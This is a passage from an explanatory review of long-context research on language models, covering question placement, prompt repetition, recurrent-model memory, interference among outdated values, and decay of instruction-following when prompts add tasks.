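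Putting the question first seemed to help in at least one case. In *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025), GPT-4o-mini tagged the relevant lines of a text before answering. With 64,000 tokens, the model did best when the question came first, which the paper attributes to more consistent tagging of the right lines. The differences are hard to interpret because each score came from only around 25 questions. Tagging also gives the model extra steps after the text in which to use the question, which removes much of the usual disadvantage of putting the question first.

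### The question on both sides of the text

The question can also go both before and after the text. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the two tasks from their experiments on position. In the lookup task with random codes, the longer-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 45.6% at its worst position. With the question at both ends, it was right every time, and all the other models were nearly perfect.

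The same change barely helped with questions about 20 or so Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly when it was anywhere else.

The question also appeared at the end in both tasks, so these results isolate the benefit of seeing it in advance. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the benefit was so uneven, but exact matching is a plausible reason. If the code has already appeared in the question, attention heads that match repeated tokens can connect the two copies when the model reaches the code in the list. A question such as "Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics?" contains no string that identifies the right passage as precisely. The model would have to judge whether each passage answers the question while processing that passage, and it apparently doesn't do this unprompted.

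### Reading the whole prompt twice

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, took the idea further by sending the entire prompt twice. Every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, so the model can use the question when processing the text and the text when processing the question. Repeating a single claim, by contrast, mainly increases that claim's share of attention.

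The three researchers, all at Google, tested seven commercial and open models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used five standard sets of questions and two tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice sets both with the question first and with the options first, which makes ten tests per model and 70 in total.

With reasoning off, repetition was significantly better in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was lenient ($p < 0.1$), but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about three or four wins and as many losses. The researchers designed two of the tasks to show the benefits of repetition, and these account for 14 of the tests. Even if all 14 were wins, repetition won 33 of the other 56.

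The most striking result came from one of those tasks, in which the model gets a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. The likely explanation is that the model processes all 50 names in the original prompt before it reaches the request, whereas repeating the prompt puts a request before the second copy of the list, so the model can identify the 25th name as it processes that copy. Leviathan and colleagues didn't examine what the models do internally, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

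Two further results support it, though:

- **Padding.** Filling the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come from giving the model more tokens to process.
- **Order of the options.** Repetition helped more when the options came before the question. In that order, a model that gets the prompt once has to process the options without knowing what they are answers to.

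What is repeated also matters. Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier study that repeated only the question and found no gain. When the task was to find a name in a list, sending the whole prompt three times often worked much better than sending it twice.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, nearly all of the benefit of repetition disappeared. Repetition improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They had expected this, because models that reason often start by restating the request, which has much the same effect as a second copy.

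*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of the prompt newer models copy while reasoning about long maths problems. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also appeared in the prompt, depending on the model. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% when the prompt grew to 64,000 tokens. Some three-token matches will be accidental, but with 64,000-token prompts, more than half of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning were also copies, which is hard to explain by chance. The paper treats this copying as wasteful and something to reduce through training. A model that copies less might again benefit from a repeated prompt.

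For many current models, then, repetition is probably unnecessary on hard questions, but it could still help on easy ones. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 adjust how much they reason and answer directly when a question doesn't seem to need reasoning. They might do so when asked for the 25th name in a list, for example. None of these studies tested whether repetition helps such models on easy questions.

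### When repeating everything hurts

A second copy doesn't make the answer longer, and Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except with very long prompts to Claude models. But the copy doubles the number of keys and values the model has to store and roughly quadruples the work of computing attention over the prompt. A second copy won't fit if the document fills most of the context window.

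Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, looked for a cheaper version that repeats only the most informative tokens. They define these as the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict from the preceding text. For a token $t_i$, the measure is

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

so a token that the model gave a probability of 90% scores about 0.1, and one that it gave 1% scores about 4.6. The word "of" usually scores low, while an unfamiliar name or a number scores high. To save time, a small added network predicts the high-scoring tokens from the model's middle layers. The system then appends those tokens to the prompt after a line asking the model to pay attention to them.

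These are the results for three small models without repetition, with everything repeated, and with only the selected tokens repeated:

| Model | Test | No repetition | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Average of seven tests | 66.9% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (school maths) | 84.2% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.5% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
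| Gemma 4 E4B | MMLU | 74.0% | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | MMLU | 54.1% | 54.8% | 54.3% |

Full repetition had the best average for Qwen, but it lowered the MMLU scores of two of the three models. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a fall of 2.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. This qualifies the results of Leviathan and colleagues, who recorded no losses but tested larger models and used a different version of the test, MMLU-Pro. On that version, full repetition lowered Qwen's score by only 0.5 points.

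Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the scores may fall because the prompt is longer. That would fit the finding that partial repetition, which adds only 15% of the tokens, didn't lower any of them. But MMLU questions are so short that even two copies make a short prompt, so dilution of attention seems an unlikely cause. The second copy may instead confuse a small model about its task.

On RULER, a set of tests with longer prompts, full repetition raised Qwen's accuracy from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000 tokens and made no difference at 16,000, where the original prompt scored 72.3%. Partial repetition reached 83.8% at 8,000 tokens and 73.2% at 16,000. These differences are small for a test with 1,300 questions. For RULER, Widjaja and colleagues also repeated more of the prompt and included the words around each selected token, because a number or name is of little use without the words that show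 what it refers to.

The method needs 59.4% of the storage for keys and values and 79.0% of the computation that full repetition needs. However, it requires training the added network separately for each model, so it is a tool for developers who run their own models rather than for people who write prompts.

### Models that have to decide what to keep

A recurrent model has a much stronger reason to want the question first, because whatever it leaves out of its fixed-size state is gone.

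Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, illustrate why the order matters with a long article about Galileo and a question about when he moved to Florence. If the question comes first, the model has to keep only one fact from the article, but if it comes last, the model has to keep every fact that somebody might ask about. They prove a version of this for comparing two sets of items. A recurrent model that reads each set once needs enough memory for the first set, even if it is the larger one, whereas a model that reads both sets twice needs only enough for the smaller one.

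Arora and colleagues found that sending the text and the question twice raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. Two transformers they tested for comparison gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, so the recurrent models' limited memory can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

The theory also suggests that a recurrent model should do better with the question first, but at least one does better with the passage first. In Ok and Lee's experiment, FalconMamba-7B was 18.5 points more accurate that way, a larger difference than the transformers' average. The passages were probably short enough to fit in its memory, so it had little need to use the question to select what to keep. But there is also direct evidence that most recurrent models don't use the question this way even when they badly need to.

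Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, gave models a list of up to 512 invented biographies and asked for one detail about one person, such as a phone number. The question always came at the end, but some prompts also included a sentence before the list saying whom or what the question would be about. If a model uses this sentence to decide what to keep, its recall should improve.

In most of the recurrent models it made almost no difference. With 16 biographies, several of them recalled only 5% to 10% of the details, and the advance notice changed that by no more than a few points. Only RWKV-7, a family of open recurrent models, benefited reliably. These are the results for its largest version, with 13.3 billion parameters:

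| What the sentence before the list gives away | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|
| The person's full name | 52 points |
| Another exact detail from the biography | 30 points |
| The person's initials | None |
| A general feature, such as the decade of birth | None |
| The kind of detail that the question will ask for | None |

The sentence helped only if it repeated a string from the biography. Someone told to remember a person born in the 1930s could easily pay more attention to a birth date of 15 August 1939, but the model would have to work out that the date fits the description.

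The model's response to being told to ignore someone is even clearer evidence that it was matching strings. Park and Yang told it that it didn't need to remember a certain person because they wouldn't ask about that person, and then asked anyway. Recall was 35 points higher than with no notice, though a model that followed the instruction should have done worse. Telling it to remember the person raised recall by 46 points, so most of the benefit came from mentioning the name, whatever the sentence said about it. Sentences about a different person had no effect.

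Park and Yang think this comes from ordinary text, where writers rarely announce what they will ask about later and usually repeat a thing's exact name when they return to it. Training a model to predict the next word therefore rewards matching names much more than following advance notice. This could also explain why transformers gain so much from an advance question in code lookup and so little with documents, although Park and Yang didn't test that.

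### What fine-tuning changes

If the problem is how the models were trained, further training of the right kind should help. Park and Yang trained their models further on 12,000 lists of biographies, always telling them truthfully beforehand what the question would be about. When they gave the exact name, RWKV-7's recall with 256 biographies rose from 8% to 97%.

Part of this improvement came from RWKV-7 becoming much better at the task in general, since its recall with 64 biographies and no notice also rose, from 13% to 84%. Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, is a better example of a model that learned to use the notice. Its recall stayed at 12% to 17% without a notice but reached 84% to 93% when the notice gave the exact name.

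The models' use of the notice improved less. Initials, which had been useless before, raised recall by 20 points in a smaller RWKV-7 and by 36 points in the largest one. General features such as the decade of birth raised it by 9 and 13 points, respectively. But no model learned to use a sentence that named only the kind of detail the question would ask for, even though such sentences made up a sixth of the training data. Using them would have helped a lot, because a model that needs only phone numbers can discard most of every biography.

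Telling the models to ignore a person still raised recall of that person by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet and by 9 points in the smaller RWKV-7, but not in the largest RWKV-7. Training only weakly encouraged the models to distinguish this instruction from one to remember the person. Because the notice was always truthful, the models were never asked about someone they had been told to ignore, and remembering that person anyway had no downside except using some memory.

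These tests measure recall rather than what the models store, so the fine-tuned models might be using the notice when they answer instead of when they process the list. Park and Yang have better evidence for a small RWKV-7 trained from scratch on random pairs of tokens. With 1,024 pairs, it recalled 95% of those announced in advance and 7.5% of the rest. When they transplanted the first layer's state from just after an announcement into a run without one, recall rose to the level it had with an announcement. The first layer evidently holds the announcement, and later layers use it to choose what to store.

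Models with a smaller state came to depend on the announcement sooner. A transformer trained on the same lists recalled everything with or without the announcement, as long as the lists were no longer than those in its training. It could still look up any pair after the question arrived, so it didn't need to select pairs in advance.

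## What happens when several earlier statements fit the same cue?

The more earlier statements fit the cue, the more often the model picks the wrong one. In a March 2026 comparison of 39 models, average accuracy at giving the latest value of a category fell from 94% when each category had 3 values to 3% when each had 300. Telling a model to forget the older values barely helps. The best scores of autumn 2026 come from a related test with only eight near-identical passages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs almost perfectly on that test in texts of up to a million tokens.

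### Older and newer competitors

Suppose a team's chat contains these three messages, with hundreds of others in between:

- Monday: the meeting is in room 12.
- Wednesday: the meeting is in room 30.
- Friday: the meeting is in room 7.

The question "Which room is the meeting in?" matches all three messages equally well. Psychologists call it interference when earlier passages compete for the same cue and recall suffers. If the question is about the current room, the older items (rooms 12 and 30) compete with the answer, which is proactive interference. If the question is about the room the team chose first, the newer items (rooms 30 and 7) compete with the answer, which is retroactive interference.

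The distracting sentence in the NoLiMa test only drew the model's attention to the wrong place. When several earlier statements fit the same cue, each competing statement also contains a wrong answer. The model can't use word overlap to tell the statements apart, so it has to rely on their order.

The attention formula suggests what to expect. Suppose the model recognises the latest of $N$ values well enough to score it 4 points above each of the others, and the rest of the text scores too low to matter. The latest value's share of attention is then

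$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + (N-1)}$$

| Illustration: number of values for the same cue | Share of attention for the latest |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 300 | 15% |

If we plot this share against the logarithm of $N$, the middle of the curve is nearly straight. Measured accuracy falls in much the same way, although it is not the same as the share of attention.

### Recalling the latest value

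In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to category values and asked for the last value of each category. In their short example, "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates about tools and landforms in between, so the right answer is "seascape". The main experiment had 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, in mixed order. The prompt named the categories before and after the stream.

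Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. It fell most slowly in the largest models. The next-largest group started at 100%, but all except one of those models scored 0% with 400 values per category. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, so these results are for models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

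When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last update. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates, many were values that had never appeared in the stream.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always contained all 46 categories, with the same number of updates for each, but the number of categories the prompt asked about varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46.

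This shows that length alone doesn't cause the failures. It is weaker evidence that the old values cause them, because each category had as many old values in the easy version as in the hard one. The two versions differed in how many answers the model had to find and write at once. Someone who needs the current state of several things may therefore get better answers by asking about a few at a time.

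The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates to one category came before any to the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero. In larger models of the same family, the drop came after more updates.

Reasoning didn't solve the problem in these models. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason before answering, and only the weakest one improved. They also prompted models to first identify where in the text the answers would be. The models correctly identified the end of the text, but their retrieval didn't improve.

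### Telling the model to forget

People can set aside outdated information when told to. Wang and Sun tested whether models can too, by inserting a sentence such as "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. With 100 updates per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

The instruction also changed which mistakes the models made. Wrong answers clustered around the instruction's position in the input, and models often gave one of the values just before it. Categories without such an instruction showed no cluster, so the instruction must have caused it.

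A likely reason is that "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" contains the words "visual art", so it is one more match for the cue, right next to the values that the model should ignore. Park and Yang's recurrent models similarly recalled a person better after being told that they needn't remember that person.

Asking the models to pay close attention to the updates that followed hardly helped either, nor did announcing a new session. A staged exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a user's question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates. This made the old updates look like part of a finished task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per category as it otherwise did with 30 to 45. However, the exchange also makes the model give less weight to earlier information the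 user may still need, and accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew.

Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of prompts on more realistic material. They used 164 real facts that had changed over time, such as who is president of Italy, with an average of about nine values each. These are the scores of two small models for the latest value:

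| Addition to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Treat older values as obsolete and keep the latest | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Reason step by step | 80.5% | 87.8% |
| Treat the values as one chain of updates | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Two solved examples | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Each of the 164 facts is worth 0.6 points, so with the instruction to treat older values as obsolete, Llama got two more facts right and Qwen got one fewer. When the prompt described the list as a chain of updates, Llama got 15 more right, which is a real improvement, but Qwen got only one more. Explaining how the values are related seems to work better than telling the model to disregard some of them, at least for a model that was having trouble with the task.

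The same weakness appears in ordinary conversation. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* describes a test of 2,000 dialogues in which a model has to disregard some information and keep the rest. Models struggled when they had to disregard something, though they did well otherwise.

An instruction to forget leaves the old text in place, where any later token can still match it. Deleting text from a prompt that the model has already processed is difficult, because the model may have used that text when processing every token after it. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *KVEraser*, explain that exact erasure requires recomputing everything after the deleted passage. Their method edits the stored keys and values instead. On the kinds of task it was trained for, it matched full recomputation for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and it increased processing time by 24%, while full recomputation increased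 it 17.6-fold. For most applications, it is simpler to leave outdated text out of the next call.

### Why the first value is easier than the latest

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used nearly the same task to compare the two kinds of interference. The researchers gave 39 models lists with 46 categories and 3 to 300 values per category, and asked for either the first value or the latest. Average accuracy for first values was 96% with 50 values per category, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy for latest values fell to 3%.

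They summarised each model's results in two scores, which average its accuracy over the whole range and give equal weight to each tenfold increase in the number of values. Here are some of those scores as a share of the maximum:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
| o1 | 99% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | 1% |

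All 39 models did better with first values. In comparable experiments with people, newer material usually disrupts older material more than the reverse.

However, the layout of the lists would make first values easier to find even if the two kinds of interference were equally strong. Each list began with 46 initial pairs, one per category, followed by the mixed updates. A model asked for the first values could copy the opening block, while the latest values were scattered among other updates.

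The result for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, is also suspicious. Its 12% is exactly what a model would score if it got everything right with 3 values per category and nothing right with 10 or more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, scored 64%. It is hard to believe that o1 couldn't find the last of ten values, so its answers may have failed for some other reason, such as reaching a length limit, a problem Wang and Sun had with reasoning models. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning helps with first values and not with latest ones, but scores like this are weak evidence that it doesn't help with latest values.

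Qiao and colleagues provide better evidence that latest values are harder to recall than first values. In their example, the list contains only presidents of Italy, one per line, so the first president is on the first line, the current one is on the last, and neither should be harder to locate. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first value correctly for 96.3% of the real facts and the latest for 75.6%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.4% and 88.4%. Rewriting the lists as stories didn't remove the difference.

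In tests with invented pairs of words, models still recalled the first value well as the number of updates rose from 32 to 512, but they recalled the latest value less often. The gap grew quickly up to about 128 updates, then levelled off in many models. It exceeded 60 points in several small and medium-sized models but was much smaller in Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the advantage of first values to the extra attention that early tokens receive. But many models recall text near the end of a long prompt better than text near the start, which should favour the latest value. Another possible explanation is that a model can mark a value as the first when it reads it, but can't mark any value as the latest, because another update may follow. Neither paper tested this explanation, which was also suggested earlier for why models have difficulty counting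 from the end of a list.

The two small models also failed in different ways. When Llama 3.1 8B got the latest value wrong, its attention and its answers both leaned towards earlier values. Qwen2.5-7B attended to the correct end of the list, but spread its attention over neighbouring values and often gave an answer that wasn't on the list at all. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the spread of attention caused the errors.

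A user would rarely notice such a failure. When models in Chattaraj and Raj's study missed the latest value, they gave an older value from the same category 56% of the time and no value 43% of the time. An older value looks as plausible as the right one, and more than 97% of wrong responses showed no sign of uncertainty. Values from outside the list made up 0.2% of the errors. This is hard to reconcile with the many invented values that Wang and Sun saw at high update counts, though the two studies may have classified incomplete answers differently.

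With 200 or more values per category, models tended to get either more than 85% of a list's latest values right or less than 5%. One successful trial with a long log is therefore poor evidence that the next will succeed.

### When discussing one item makes the others harder to recall

Competition can also come from text the model writes itself. In people, practising some items from a group makes it harder to recall the rest, which is called retrieval-induced forgetting. Li and Wang report a similar effect in two Qwen2.5 models in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (ICML 2026). After a model had elaborated on one of several related items in its prompt, it recalled fewer of the others. For example, a model that has just written several paragraphs about one of five job applicants might leave out some of the other four when asked about them.

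A request to list every item by name reversed almost all of the loss if it came after the elaboration. The same text was much less useful before it:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall lost after elaborating on one item | 11.2 points | 24.9 points |
| Share of the loss recovered, list afterwards | 100% | 98% |
| Share of the loss recovered, list beforehand | About half | −5% |

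Li and Wang describe the difference between 98% and −5% as a gap of 103 percentage points. These percentages are shares of a 24.9-point loss, so the timing of the list changed recall by about 26 points. The early list lowered the larger model's recall by only about one point, so it is safer to say that the early list didn't help.

Li and Wang argue that recall recovers because the model uses the list as a fresh copy of the original items, not because the list reminds it to look at the originals again. They found that after the list, attention from the model's later layers to the original items fell to 0.42 times its normal level. They also blocked attention to the elaboration, which should have restored recall if the elaboration was merely drawing attention away from the originals, but recall got worse by 21% of the original loss.

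The drop in attention is good evidence that the answers came from the new list, but weaker evidence that the originals were still suppressed, because a second copy of the names would take some of the attention even if the originals were fully accessible. The blocking result is also hard to interpret, since blocking part of the text can disrupt a model in other ways, as it apparently did in Ok and Lee's experiment.

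If the list works by giving the model a fresh copy of the names, that would explain why timing matters so much. A list written after the model elaborates on one item comes between that elaboration and the next question, whereas a list written beforehand is followed by several paragraphs about a single item. But the list repeats only the names, so if the model needs the second applicant's salary requirements, it still has to find them in the original text. These results don't show whether the list makes that any easier.

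The effect was more than twice as large in the larger model, whereas larger models generally handled Wang and Sun's updates better. Both Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

### Picking one of eight near-identical passages

AI companies now often report results on a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model gets a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it has to retrieve the response to one of those requests. For example, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model might have to reproduce the poem that answered the fifth. All eight poems fit the cue "poem about rain", so the model also has to use their order to find the right one.

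The number of matching statements makes a large difference. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 95.2% on a version of the test with two matching requests and up to 128,000 tokens. The version with eight was still hard for most models in spring 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models with million-token windows. Near that length, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%.

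Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, published in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September. The two companies use their own versions of the test and different text lengths, so their scores aren't directly comparable:

| Model | Version of the test | Shorter texts | Longest texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 84.9% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% (1 million) |
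| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 91.8% (128,000 tokens) | 54.0% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |

Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long texts. That seems right for this kind of question, but OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a quick answer from the same model may be less reliable. OpenAI's table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models.

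MRCR leaves out much of what made the update task hard. It has eight competitors rather than hundreds, the model retrieves one passage at a time instead of 46 values, and the question specifies which instance the user wants. A model could score 100% on MRCR and still give an outdated room when someone asks where the meeting is. That person doesn't mention that there have been three announcements, so the model has to notice the older ones and realise that the latest replaces them.

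### What a larger context window does and doesn't cure

With a larger context window, an application no longer has to drop or summarise the early part of a conversation, so the first announcement of a room is still in the input if someone asks about it.

A longer context window does not by itself reduce the competition between passages, and it can increase it. A window that holds a year of messages instead of a week's can contain many more statements that fit the same cue. Among 30 open models, Wang and Sun found that model size predicted resistance to interference from older values ($p = 0.005$), while context window length did not ($p = 0.886$). Chattaraj and Raj also found no relationship between window length and recall of first values, with window length explaining only 0.3% of the variation between models.

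The two studies reach different conclusions about whether larger models are better at recalling the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj found that model size explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values but only 6% for latest values. However, they used estimated sizes for closed models, and some look wrong. For example, they list GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, at the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5. Wang and Sun restricted their analysis to open models, whose sizes are known, so their result is more trustworthy on this point.

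The size of a model's advertised window is also a poor guide to its MRCR score. The three models in the spring comparison all had a limit of a million tokens, yet the best scored about three times as high as the worst. GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on texts of the same length, so the improvement must come from better use of the window rather than a larger one.

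## Are instructions forgotten in the way facts are?

Instructions are forgotten only partly in the way facts are. Long or competing text weakens recall of both, but a model usually recalls a fact because someone asks about it, while a standing instruction applies without anyone mentioning it at that moment. When a prompt added five maths problems to a writing task, OpenAI's o4-mini kept to the required format 67% of the time instead of 86%. Over conversations of 28 turns, models playing a student with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) lost most of the symptoms they had shown at the start. Reminders help, though probably less than the most striking figures suggest.

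### Repeating an instruction and acting on it

Someone who has promised to post a letter can walk past the postbox, yet repeat the promise word for word when asked later. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment prospective memory, and they test it separately from memory for past events. Suppose a user has given a language model an instruction about bullet points. If the user later asks "What did I say about bullet points?", they repeat words from the instruction and tell the model to look for it. They do neither when they say "Write up the incident", even though the instruction applies to the write-up.

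*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for every response to begin with the letter "o", then asks about sport and about a paint set. The paper's system for small models includes in the prompt only earlier exchanges that resemble the current question, but keeps standing instructions in a separate block at the start of every prompt. Removing that block cut the instruction-following score from 8.18 to 1.95. Without the block, the system could leave the instruction out of the prompt, so the drop shows a weakness of searching by topic rather than of attention. Attention also works by matching, but training can teach a model to attend to instructions whatever the topic.

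Some evidence suggests that models, too, can still describe an instruction they have stopped following. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept describing their assigned persona consistently when asked directly, while their unprompted behaviour moved away from it. Most other studies of instructions measure only behaviour, so they can't show whether a model that broke a rule could still have repeated it.

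### Adding a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), Mittal tested whether models follow formatting instructions while doing another task. The study used 90 prompts from IFEval, a standard test in which a program checks whether an answer follows an instruction. The prompts covered 15 kinds of format, such as all capitals, no commas, exactly three bullet points or a fixed closing phrase. Mittal added a second task after each prompt and counted how many answers still passed.

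In another version, the format came first under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and the prompt ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Each cell gives the pass rate without and with these additions:

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% / – | 89.3% / – | 88.9% / – |
| Trivia question | 82.2% / 93.3% | 83.0% / 92.2% | 87.8% / 92.2% |
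| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% / 94.8% | 77.4% / 92.2% | 86.2% / 93.3% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% / 94.8% | 78.5% / 91.5% | 81.9% / 90.0% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% / 95.6% | 84.4% / 100% | 84.4% / 100% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% / 92.6% | 72.2% / 100% | 70.4% / 98.1% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% / 98.4% | 78.9% / 100% | 86.8% / 100% |

Without the heading and reminder, the added tasks lowered the pass rate by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 2–21%. The figures for five maths problems are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for o4-mini of 53.7% to 79.6%.

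The type of format made a large difference. When one maths problem was added, DeepSeek's pass rate for fixed closing phrases fell by 50 percentage points, as did Llama's for answers in JSON, a data format. Pass rates for bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token the model writes, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens about something else. Each type of format was tested with only six prompts, so a fall of 50 points amounts to three prompts.

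### Forgotten, or applied to only one task?

Mittal also read 187 answers that completed the added task correctly but broke a format the model had followed when the task was absent. In one, o4-mini had to write a rap about Alexander the Great and finish the song with "Peace!" and no words after it. The rap ended with "Peace!", and the summary of a news article followed. The program marked this as a failure because "Peace!" was not the end of the whole answer.

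It is hard to call that forgetting, because the song ended the way the user asked. In another failure, o4-mini followed an instruction to list three names for a dog in exactly three bullet points, then used four more bullets for the steps of a maths problem. Other cases are clearer examples of forgetting. One prompt banned commas from the whole response, and DeepSeek avoided them while rewriting a sentence but used two in the arithmetic that followed.

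Of the 187 failures, 169 belong to categories that Mittal describes similarly, in which the model applied the format to one part of its answer but not the rest. So these models rarely lost the instruction completely. More often, they stopped applying it when the task changed, sometimes for a defensible reason.

This also weakens the finding about endings, because a second task placed after the first puts more text after a closing phrase. In a separate experiment, Mittal listed the formats as numbered constraints at the start of the prompt. DeepSeek then added a required postscript every time and Llama did so 98.6% of the time, but o4-mini did so only 77.8% of the time.

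### How much of the recovery came from the reminder?

The heading and the final reminder appeared together, so the main experiment can't separate their effects. The version with the reminder also dropped the original writing task and kept only its format, which left the model with one task instead of two. Answers to a single maths problem shrank from an average of 624 tokens to 317. There was also no rap to write, so "Peace!" could only mean the end of the whole answer.

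That could also explain why models given an added task and a reminder usually did better than models given neither. If the reminder had only undone the effect of the added task, it should have brought models back to about 86–89%, not to 100%.

The experiment with numbered constraints gives a better estimate of the final reminder's effect, because Mittal changed only whether the prompt included it. The reminder raised the share of answers that met every constraint by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Across conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of 20 or more, but each condition had only ten prompts. The numbered list already made the formats prominent, so a reminder might do more for an instruction in the middle of a paragraph. A reminder is easy to add, but these results give little reason to expect compliance near 100%.

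Following a format may also make the model worse at the task. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points on single maths problems and by 6 to 10 on multiple-choice questions, but barely affected trivia. Mittal highlights a much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but the first score is for one problem without a format and the second is for three problems with a format. The model scored 54% with five problems, so something other than difficulty must have affected the result.

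Some of the smaller losses may come from the grading. If a multiple-choice answer didn't contain a phrase such as "The answer is (B)", the program took the first capital letter from A to D as the model's choice. In an answer written entirely in capitals, that letter could come from any word.

### The number and order of instructions

Models follow a smaller share of the instructions in a prompt as the list gets longer. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attached up to ten checkable instructions to each of 538 questions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five open models, followed 88% of the instructions when there were two per question and 66% when there were ten.

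The chance of following all the instructions falls faster still. If a model follows each instruction with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it follows all $n$ with probability $p^n$. At 89% each, it follows all five only 56% of the time. In Mittal's experiment, o4-mini followed all five instructions in 55% of answers, and in 32.5% when it also had three maths problems to solve. If failures are independent, 32.5% corresponds to about 80% per instruction, so the maths probably made each instruction harder to follow.

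Instructions can also conflict, so a model that breaks one may not have forgotten it. For example, writing at least 300 words without repeating any is nearly impossible, though neither instruction is hard to remember. Elder and colleagues gave a model the instructions in pairs and counted the answers that broke at least one of the two. Sets of instructions with higher counts had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for sets of two and −0.37 for sets of ten. However, a pair also gets a high count if one instruction is difficult on its own, so the correlation doesn't measure conflict alone.

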